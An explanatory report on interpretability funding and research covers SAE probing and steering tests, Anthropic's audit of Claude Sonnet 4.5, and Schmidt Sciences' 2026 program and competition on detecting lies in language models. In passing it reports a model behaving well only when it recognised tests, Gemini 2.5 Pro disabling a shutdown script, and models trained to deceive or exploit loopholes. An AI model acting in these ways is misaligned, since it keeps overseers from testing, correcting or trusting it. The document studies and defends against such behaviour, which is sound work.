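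Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss abstract ideas. *Steering LLMs?* offered a partial rebuttal on this point, with SAEs performing nearly as well as LoRA. But LoRA was well behind prompting on AxBench, and choosing the SAE features took supervision, even though the main advantage of SAEs is that they don't need labeled data.

### Probing with poor data

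Probing seemed a more promising use for SAEs. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so with little data it may learn accidental patterns. A probe limited to a few readable SAE features might be less likely to learn them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeling up to half the examples at random, or testing on a different kind of text from the training data.

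Training probes on dozens of SAEs and reporting only the one that does best on the test can make SAEs look good in such a study. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose among five standard methods. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the chosen method's test scores improved.

With plenty of balanced data, someone choosing probes by their validation results would have picked a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes looked best for up to 40 tasks but did not improve average performance. Validation data would mislead when labels were wrong or text had been changed, so for those cases the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. The SAE probe was no better with wrong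 labels and often worse on changed text.

A probe can fail even when its features are readable. An SAE probe for detecting sentences with the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, including one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. On text in another language, the probe did slightly better when the researchers kept only the feature for mentions of living rooms.

The features helped the team find mislabeled examples and misleading patterns in the data, but simpler methods found them too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until somebody worked hard on the baseline, and then the improvement disappeared. The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, so they are less likely to have neglected the SAE side of the comparison.

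### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task that developers care about. They trained probes to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safeguards. They used about 4,000 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful. For instance, one might quote a dangerous request and ask for synonyms of its key words.

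An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when the team trained them on the SAEs' reconstructions, which showed that the reconstructions lacked some of the relevant information.

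SAEs did help with the experiment itself. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team realized that only the harmless examples contained questions and removed the difference. The fix probably improved the ordinary probe as well, so the final comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such concept, in which case the ordinary probe had combined many other concepts. They changed course partly because of this experiment and partly because other researchers had found similar results for probing, steering and removing knowledge, with successes mostly on narrow tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they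 beat the baselines.

The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring odd behavior and said it would welcome research on their fundamental limitations. It continued to work on interpretability and planned to study reasoning models and models deliberately trained to deceive.

The three tests are not fully independent. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, both at Google DeepMind, worked on the second and third, and Nanda advised the AxBench team on choosing SAE features. All three used SAEs from Gemma Scope, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results with another model and another set of SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later reached a similar conclusion by testing SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE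 designs found only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

### Tracing circuits and auditing models

Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile moved from single features to the connections between them. In March 2025 they published circuit tracing, which uses a tool related to the SAE to follow a model's steps toward an answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A Dallas feature activates one for Texas, and the Texas and "capital" features together activate Austin. The team also found a model planning its rhymes in advance. This work partly answers the complaint that SAEs describe intermediate results without explaining how the model produces them. But the researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand,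 and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

Anthropic also ran an auditing exercise. One team trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the exercise but points out that the auditors had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

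Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before the model's release in 2025, is a better example because the problem was real. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

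Black-box methods would have been hard to use here because the model could recognize AI-written text, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce more realistic tests. The direction may also have contained something related to misbehavior, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%, though the Google DeepMind team considered this unlikely.

The audit was a success for interpretability researchers but not for SAEs. Lindsey's team got its best results from a direction based on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. A foundation could count this as a return on its money if it had paid for general skill in working with a model's internals, but not if it had paid for better SAEs.

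### Whether interpretability deserved more money

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei asked AI companies, academics and independent researchers to do more interpretability research, and asked other scientists, especially neuroscientists, to consider joining them. He did not mention foundations, but academics and independent researchers need funding.

Like Olah in 2021, Amodei starts from the limits of testing, and compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. Nanda used to find this argument convincing. In May, his *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) agreed that black-box methods have deep flaws but argued that interpretability has equally serious ones, as researchers who find no sign of deception inside a model can't be sure they haven't missed it. Nanda wanted to refute the view that interpretability is the only reliable way to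 detect deception, and later added a correction saying that Amodei hadn't made that claim.

Nanda's own team soon found a case in which black-box methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers found confusion in its written reasoning about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

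Amodei also believed that interpretability could mature in time. He would bet strongly that it would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027. But he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the research could easily come too late. He therefore wanted to speed it up, though someone less hopeful could argue for funding methods that already work.

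In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott rejected the optimism altogether. They reviewed about a decade of methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed. For example, some of the maps that supposedly show which parts of an image a classifier relies on barely change when researchers randomize layers of the network. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in a large model, but their explanation held up less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. SAEs were the latest example. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns "roughly nonexistent".

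They also argued on theoretical grounds that nobody can compress a leading model's terabytes of parameters into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong objection to trying to understand a whole network, but a weaker one when an auditor has a single question. Lindsey's team learned something important about Sonnet 4.5 from the direction they subtracted, without explaining most of the model.

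The audit, which came months after their article, makes "roughly nonexistent" hard to defend now. But it also supports the alternative they recommended, representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and uses those patterns to change a model's behavior, without first working out the individual mechanisms. Steering against awareness of being tested is very similar to this approach. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he, like Amodei, had a stake in where the money went. AxBench gives reason for caution about representation engineering too, because linear artificial tomography, a method from the original work on it, scored 0.127 for steering, below the SAEs' 0.165.

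The dispute was therefore partly about which research on models' internals to fund. Under Open Philanthropy's call, representation engineering could compete for the same money as SAEs. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted fewer resources for mechanistic interpretability in particular, and a strategy that assumes it will fail, though they didn't ask researchers to stop completely. The newsletter edition of their article overstated DeepMind's decision in its opening, which said the company was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability. The edition on the AI Frontiers site correctly limited this to SAEs.

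More money may not help a field much, even if the field can succeed. Amodei argued that it would help interpretability, because parts of the work need little computing power and suit academics. He also complained that academia sometimes resisted the subject. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspected that interpretability already got too much attention because of the views of "Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They named no grantmaker and gave no amounts, and Open Philanthropy's identifiable grants do little to support this suspicion.

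Nanda took a position in between. He wanted a portfolio of imperfect safeguards and thought interpretability was worth investing in because it might catch what other methods miss. He didn't expect any method to make superintelligent AI reliably safe, and suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for reliability. For the dangerous but less capable systems likely to come earlier, interpretability probably wouldn't be his first choice, since monitoring a model's written reasoning looked easier. A researcher who works on control commented on the post that safety researchers had put an unreasonable emphasis on interpretability for years. The researcher added that interpretability doesn't obviously help people who already know a model is scheming and still want to use it safely.

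The people who published the negative results didn't generally conclude that foundations should leave the field. Christopher Potts, one of the AxBench researchers, defended interpretability that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He called it an awkward time, with successes increasing fast while outsiders remained skeptical or dismissive.

### Pragmatic or ambitious research

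By July, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out its new approach in December. It had given up on completely reverse engineering networks and now started from a safety problem. The researchers would find a task on current models that measures progress on that problem, then try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. They regretted much of their 2024 research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had focused on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they had learned little about whether SAEs could give a readable account of any activation. Tests on practical tasks had taught them far more. They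 still considered SAEs powerful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

They wanted some ambitious work to continue, but argued that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good with the pragmatic approach, because curiosity already draws plenty of people to basic science. A foundation faces much the same question about where its next grant would do more good.

A few days later, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's research on GPT-4's SAE, defended the ambitious program in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compared pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. He also argued that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on future models, which may be very different.

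Gao reported that his team could now explain simple behaviors of language models with about half a dozen channels and neurons. In 2022, researchers had explained one behavior of similar complexity with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. However, Gao's team had trained new models to have few connections, while the earlier researchers had studied an existing model. Gao thought extending the technique to existing models would be feasible. He also admitted that every current method scored zero on the strictest tests yet devised.

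A commenter on his post doubted that anyone could understand a whole model, since it contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Another thought that ambitious research might be worth more in the long run, because developers who repeatedly use a probe to select models may end up with models that the probe can't read, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a third contribution to the debate, credits the pragmatists with testing their work on real behavior but argues that both camps are missing something.

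Open Philanthropy's call didn't fully match either side's position. Its starred area on applications required strong baselines and was close to what Nanda's team recommended ten months later. But the foundation also wanted more toy models, which Nanda's team would now support only with an especially convincing link to safety. Gao's sparse models belong to the area on more transparent architectures, where the foundation had set a high bar. His list of promising directions also includes parameter decomposition, which the foundation had asked for, and the theory behind Timaeus, which the foundation already funded.

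### What the foundation could have known

The dates of published results don't show that Open Philanthropy began to doubt SAEs after the laboratories did, so they don't support the claim that it was following the laboratories.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | AxBench and the review for Schmidt Sciences |
| February 6 | Open Philanthropy's call |
| Later in February | Kantamneni and colleagues on probing |
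| March | DeepMind's change of priority; Anthropic's circuit tracing |
| April | Amodei's essay; first applications due on April 15 |
| May | Nanda; Hendrycks and Hiscott |

The foundation had asked for alternatives to SAEs more than a month before DeepMind's team announced its decision. Its staff could not yet cite that decision, but they could draw on several sources from outside the largest laboratories, including SAEBench, Eoin Farrell's experiment on removing dangerous knowledge, and the writing of Jake Mendel and Lucius Bushnaq. Some people at DeepMind used the same evidence. Smith and colleagues referred readers to Sharkey and colleagues for a list of SAE faults, and Nanda and Arthur Conmy had helped write both works.

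Open Philanthropy was especially close to AxBench, which provided some of the strongest evidence against SAEs. The foundation's grants supported the research, and Wu and colleagues thanked Mendel, who worked on the call, for discussions about the project's direction and framing. Atticus Geiger, one of Wu's coauthors, also led a group that the foundation funded.

Publication dates can't rule out private influence. Nanda had become more pessimistic about reverse engineering since mid-2024, and he appears in the AxBench acknowledgments next to Mendel. In a field this small, the foundation's staff or its unnamed advisors may well have heard about DeepMind's disappointment before it became public.

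It is also hard to infer much about the grants from the dates. Open Philanthropy expected decisions to take months, so its staff could have read everything in the table before making many of them. In March, Smith and colleagues had named generating hypotheses about collections of text as one of a few areas where SAEs still showed promise. In June, the foundation funded Emma Pierson's project at Berkeley, which uses SAEs for that purpose. The suggestion may have influenced the staff, but they had already asked for practical uses of SAEs in February.

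## Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call on deceptive behavior

Schmidt Sciences left interpretability out of its 2024 agenda but opened a call devoted to it in spring 2026. The call was for methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behavior in language models, and the methods had to beat baselines that don't use a model's internals.

### How the program came about

Peter Hase, an interpretability researcher who had worked at Anthropic, Google and Meta, joined Schmidt Sciences in 2025. In a July post, Hase (2025) described the job as supporting AI safety and interpretability. He had also become a visiting researcher at Stanford, where he worked with Christopher Potts, one of the AxBench researchers. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Peter Hase*, he works on both its interpretability program and its broader trustworthy AI program.

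In a 2024 podcast episode, AXRP's *35*, Hase had already discussed whether language models have beliefs, whether those beliefs are located in specific parts of the network, and whether researchers can change them by editing those parts.

The new program's first announced project was a competition in which red teams would collect examples of deceptive output and blue teams would build detectors without knowing what kinds of deception the tests contained. Schmidt Sciences argued in *AI Interpretability* that this blinded design would force blue teams to show that interpretability tools work in practice. It chose deception because leading models were increasingly deferring too much to users or knowingly giving them harmful advice, and it thought a model's internals might show when this was happening.

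### What the pilot call offered

The call was out by March 23, 2026, when UC Santa Cruz sent it to science faculty (*Open call*, 2026). Proposals were due on May 26. Projects could last one to three years and cost between $300,000 and $1 million, and applicants could ask for time on the foundation's own computers instead of money for computing. Schmidt Sciences called the program a pilot and said that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a significantly larger investment.

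The foundation defined deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true, or as the best action. For example, a model that tells a user Sydney is the capital of Australia is deceptive if it internally represents Canberra as the capital, but mistaken if it has learned the wrong city. The definition also covered expressing misleading confidence, omitting information the user needs, putting agreeableness ahead of truth, tampering with evidence, and making false claims about the model's own abilities.

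Schmidt Sciences said that probes trained on labeled examples were the best current method for detecting deceptive behavior. It expected white-box monitoring to be most useful where people can't easily check whether an answer is correct. Probes had done well in 2025 on AxBench and in Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, but neither test was about lying. The foundation acknowledged that nobody had a universal detector of deception.

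### Detection, steering and applications

Detection projects could use probes, study a model's representations in more detail, or train models to be easier to monitor. Black-box tests were in scope as baselines. The foundation also wanted research on the trade-offs in monitoring, which matter a lot when deception is rare. Suppose one reply in a thousand is deceptive, and a detector flags 90% of deceptive replies but also 1% of honest ones. In a million replies, it will flag 900 deceptive ones and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

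The foundation was especially interested in steering methods that beat both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. These methods should change the targeted behavior without side effects and work in realistic tests where the model writes its own answers. A few published results were encouraging, including one in which steering for truthfulness carried over to new kinds of data. However, no method could make a model completely truthful.

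The foundation also welcomed negative results showing that fine-tuning consistently beats steering based on interpretability. It called such fine-tuning "blackbox", even though it changes a model's weights, presumably because it doesn't require understanding them. Such a result was plausible, since LoRA fine-tuning had beaten every white-box steering method on AxBench. A researcher who expected steering to lose could therefore apply honestly, which makes any positive results from the program somewhat easier to believe.

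The applications direction covered using these methods to learn about models or help people. For example, a researcher could build a display that shows how truthful a model's answer seems, or use a detector to check whether some other kind of training makes a model less honest. Others might study debates between models, or groups of agents that deceive one another.

### The exclusion of some SAE research

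The call excluded research on SAE objectives (their training losses) unless it evaluated effects on monitoring or steering. This ruled out much of the work on better SAE designs that had been popular in 2024, but applicants could still train a deception probe on SAE features or steer with them.

As with work on SAE objectives, the call excluded projects on forecasting how models generalize, auditing models in general, or eliciting hidden capabilities unless they explicitly evaluated the effect on monitoring, steering or assessing deception.

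The university group's proposal for a new SAE loss function would be ineligible under Schmidt Sciences' call because the group had measured only reconstruction error. It was eligible but weak under Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

Changing the loss so that some features could track a token's position would have strengthened the proposal in 2025, but it wouldn't help in 2026 because explaining position better doesn't show whether anyone can detect a lie.

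The project would be eligible if it tested whether the new SAE stops a model from concealing information, since the foundation counted such omissions as deceptive. In the invented results for that test, the new SAE beat prompting only when combined with the best prompt, and the combination reduced the rate of concealment to 9%. The group would also have to compare the combination with fine-tuning, and it should try the best prompt with ordinary steering. If that also reduces the rate to 9%, steering is useful but the new loss function isn't.

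Open Philanthropy had discouraged small changes to SAEs, but Schmidt Sciences would consider one if the group measured its effect on deception.

### The competition

Cadenza Labs, a research group that works on lie detection, led the competition with the foundation and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers study large open models. The organizers wanted to know how much white-box access adds to black-box tools. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* lists the payments offered to each red team: $10,000, up to $2,000 for computing, and another $15,000 for a dataset that met an agreed specification. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* reports that nine teams produced datasets and that detector developers competed for $50,000. If all nine teams received the maximum, the total, including the $50,000, was $293,000, slightly less than the smallest grant in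 the pilot call.

Nineteen teams submitted detectors in July 2026. In the black-box track, they could question the suspect model and use a smaller, trusted model as a judge. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities. The research group EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month. Its *aletheia retrospective* gives its scores on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The scores below are AUROCs (the measure AxBench used for detection, on which guessing gets 0.5), averaged over three families of models.

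| Detector | Access | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' judge | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organizers' best white-box probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

EleutherAI's black-box detector first has a judge answer the user's question without seeing the suspect model's final reply. The judge then rewrites that reply as a list of factual claims and decides whether it is honest or deceptive. The white-box version also has the suspect model assess its own conversation, and measures how strongly it leans toward "no" or "yes". This version uses a linear probe only when the suspect model has used tools and the judge finds no factual claims to check.

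White-box access raised EleutherAI's mean score by about 0.02. The gap was similar for SAIN Groningen, which overtook EleutherAI on the last day with roughly 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. EleutherAI also tested five of its own linear probes on other datasets. Each probe did very well on some kinds of deception but scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

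These results weaken the claim that supervised probes are the best detectors, at least for lies unlike those in the training data. However, they come from validation data, while the final ranking depended on hidden test sets. The white-box scores for the Qwen models may also be too low. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), it is not known whether the official white-box readings of these models included their adapters, the small sets of extra weights that taught some of them to lie. Without an adapter, a detector would examine a different model from the one that lied.

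Judges could also guess whether a denial was false from whether they could answer the question themselves, an advantage they might lose in real use. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same reply denying knowledge of the answer. Nothing in the reply shows which denials are false, yet three judges scored between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking only whether another model could answer the question scored about 0.82. Such guesses can work because language models learn from much of the same text, but they wouldn't help with information that only the model being judged has, such as a hidden goal.

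### Can anyone know what a model represents as true?

The foundation's definition requires researchers to know what a model represents as true, but the competition couldn't measure this directly. Its organizers inferred a model's beliefs from statements it made consistently when it wasn't pressured to lie. Because the labels came from outputs, a probe would get no credit for finding a belief the model never expressed.

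One objection to the definition is that a model may not have one stable belief for a detector to find. One of the models in the competition insisted that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. If it calls Fiji a country in other conversations, it may be lying when it denies this. Or its training may have taught it an association that overrides the correct answer in certain contexts, in which case it isn't hiding anything.

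In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that existing model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If a probe detects no lie in such a model, researchers can't tell whether the probe failed or the model wasn't lying.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. When they prompted 31 other models to lie, all four lie detectors they tested worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies), partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were readable in the reasoning.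 They concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

A defender of the call could reply that a detector only has to separate honest from deceptive answers when the outputs look alike, not settle what a belief is, and that activations sometimes make this possible. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Gemma 2 model answered questions honestly, then answered the same questions wrongly when prompted to deceive. The researchers grouped the wrong answers by how confidently the model gave them. As the model's confidence rose, a black-box detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the score of a detector that read the activations stayed near 0.95.

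The experiment tested only one model, and the black-box detector used the output probabilities without checking whether the answer was true. A judge who knew the answers might have done much better. Still, the activations contained information that was missing from the model's apparent confidence.

The reply is convincing for facts that researchers can test the model on beforehand. It is weaker for hidden goals, which concerned Olah in 2021, because researchers have no known answers to check those against. A probe trained on lies about capitals and trivia would have to generalize to lies about a plan, and EleutherAI's probes often failed on much smaller changes. The call included research on this problem, since the foundation wanted tools that work in realistic cases beyond academic benchmarks.

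### Other calls in 2026

Schmidt Sciences also included interpretability in its wider 2026 call on trustworthy AI. In the call's agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the foundation asked when models behave as if they have internal representations of beliefs and goals, so it didn't treat the assumption behind its pilot call as settled. It also asked whether researchers can look inside a model and detect that it is pursuing a substitute goal, such as users' approval instead of helpfulness, and when interventions on features or circuits have advantages over ordinary training. In 2024, the foundation had refused to fund new methods for such interventions.

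Some projects too broad for the pilot, including research on how models generalize, could therefore apply here. Grants could also be much larger. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, and said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger grants. Applications closed on May 17, nine days before those for the pilot. No share of the money was reserved for interpretability, so interpretability proposals competed with those on testing, oversight and groups of agents.

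The foundation planned to notify applicants to both calls in the summer. It does not appear to have announced awards from the interpretability pilot by early December 2026.

It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving issued a comparable call in 2026. Its closest known call, from February 2025, was much broader. It continued to fund research on deception, however. GW Engineering's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reported in February that Coefficient Giving had awarded $820,000 to support the work of Shi Feng, a George Washington University researcher who studies when and how models learn to mislead their human supervisors. Schmidt Sciences was also funding Feng's research on deception before its pilot call opened.
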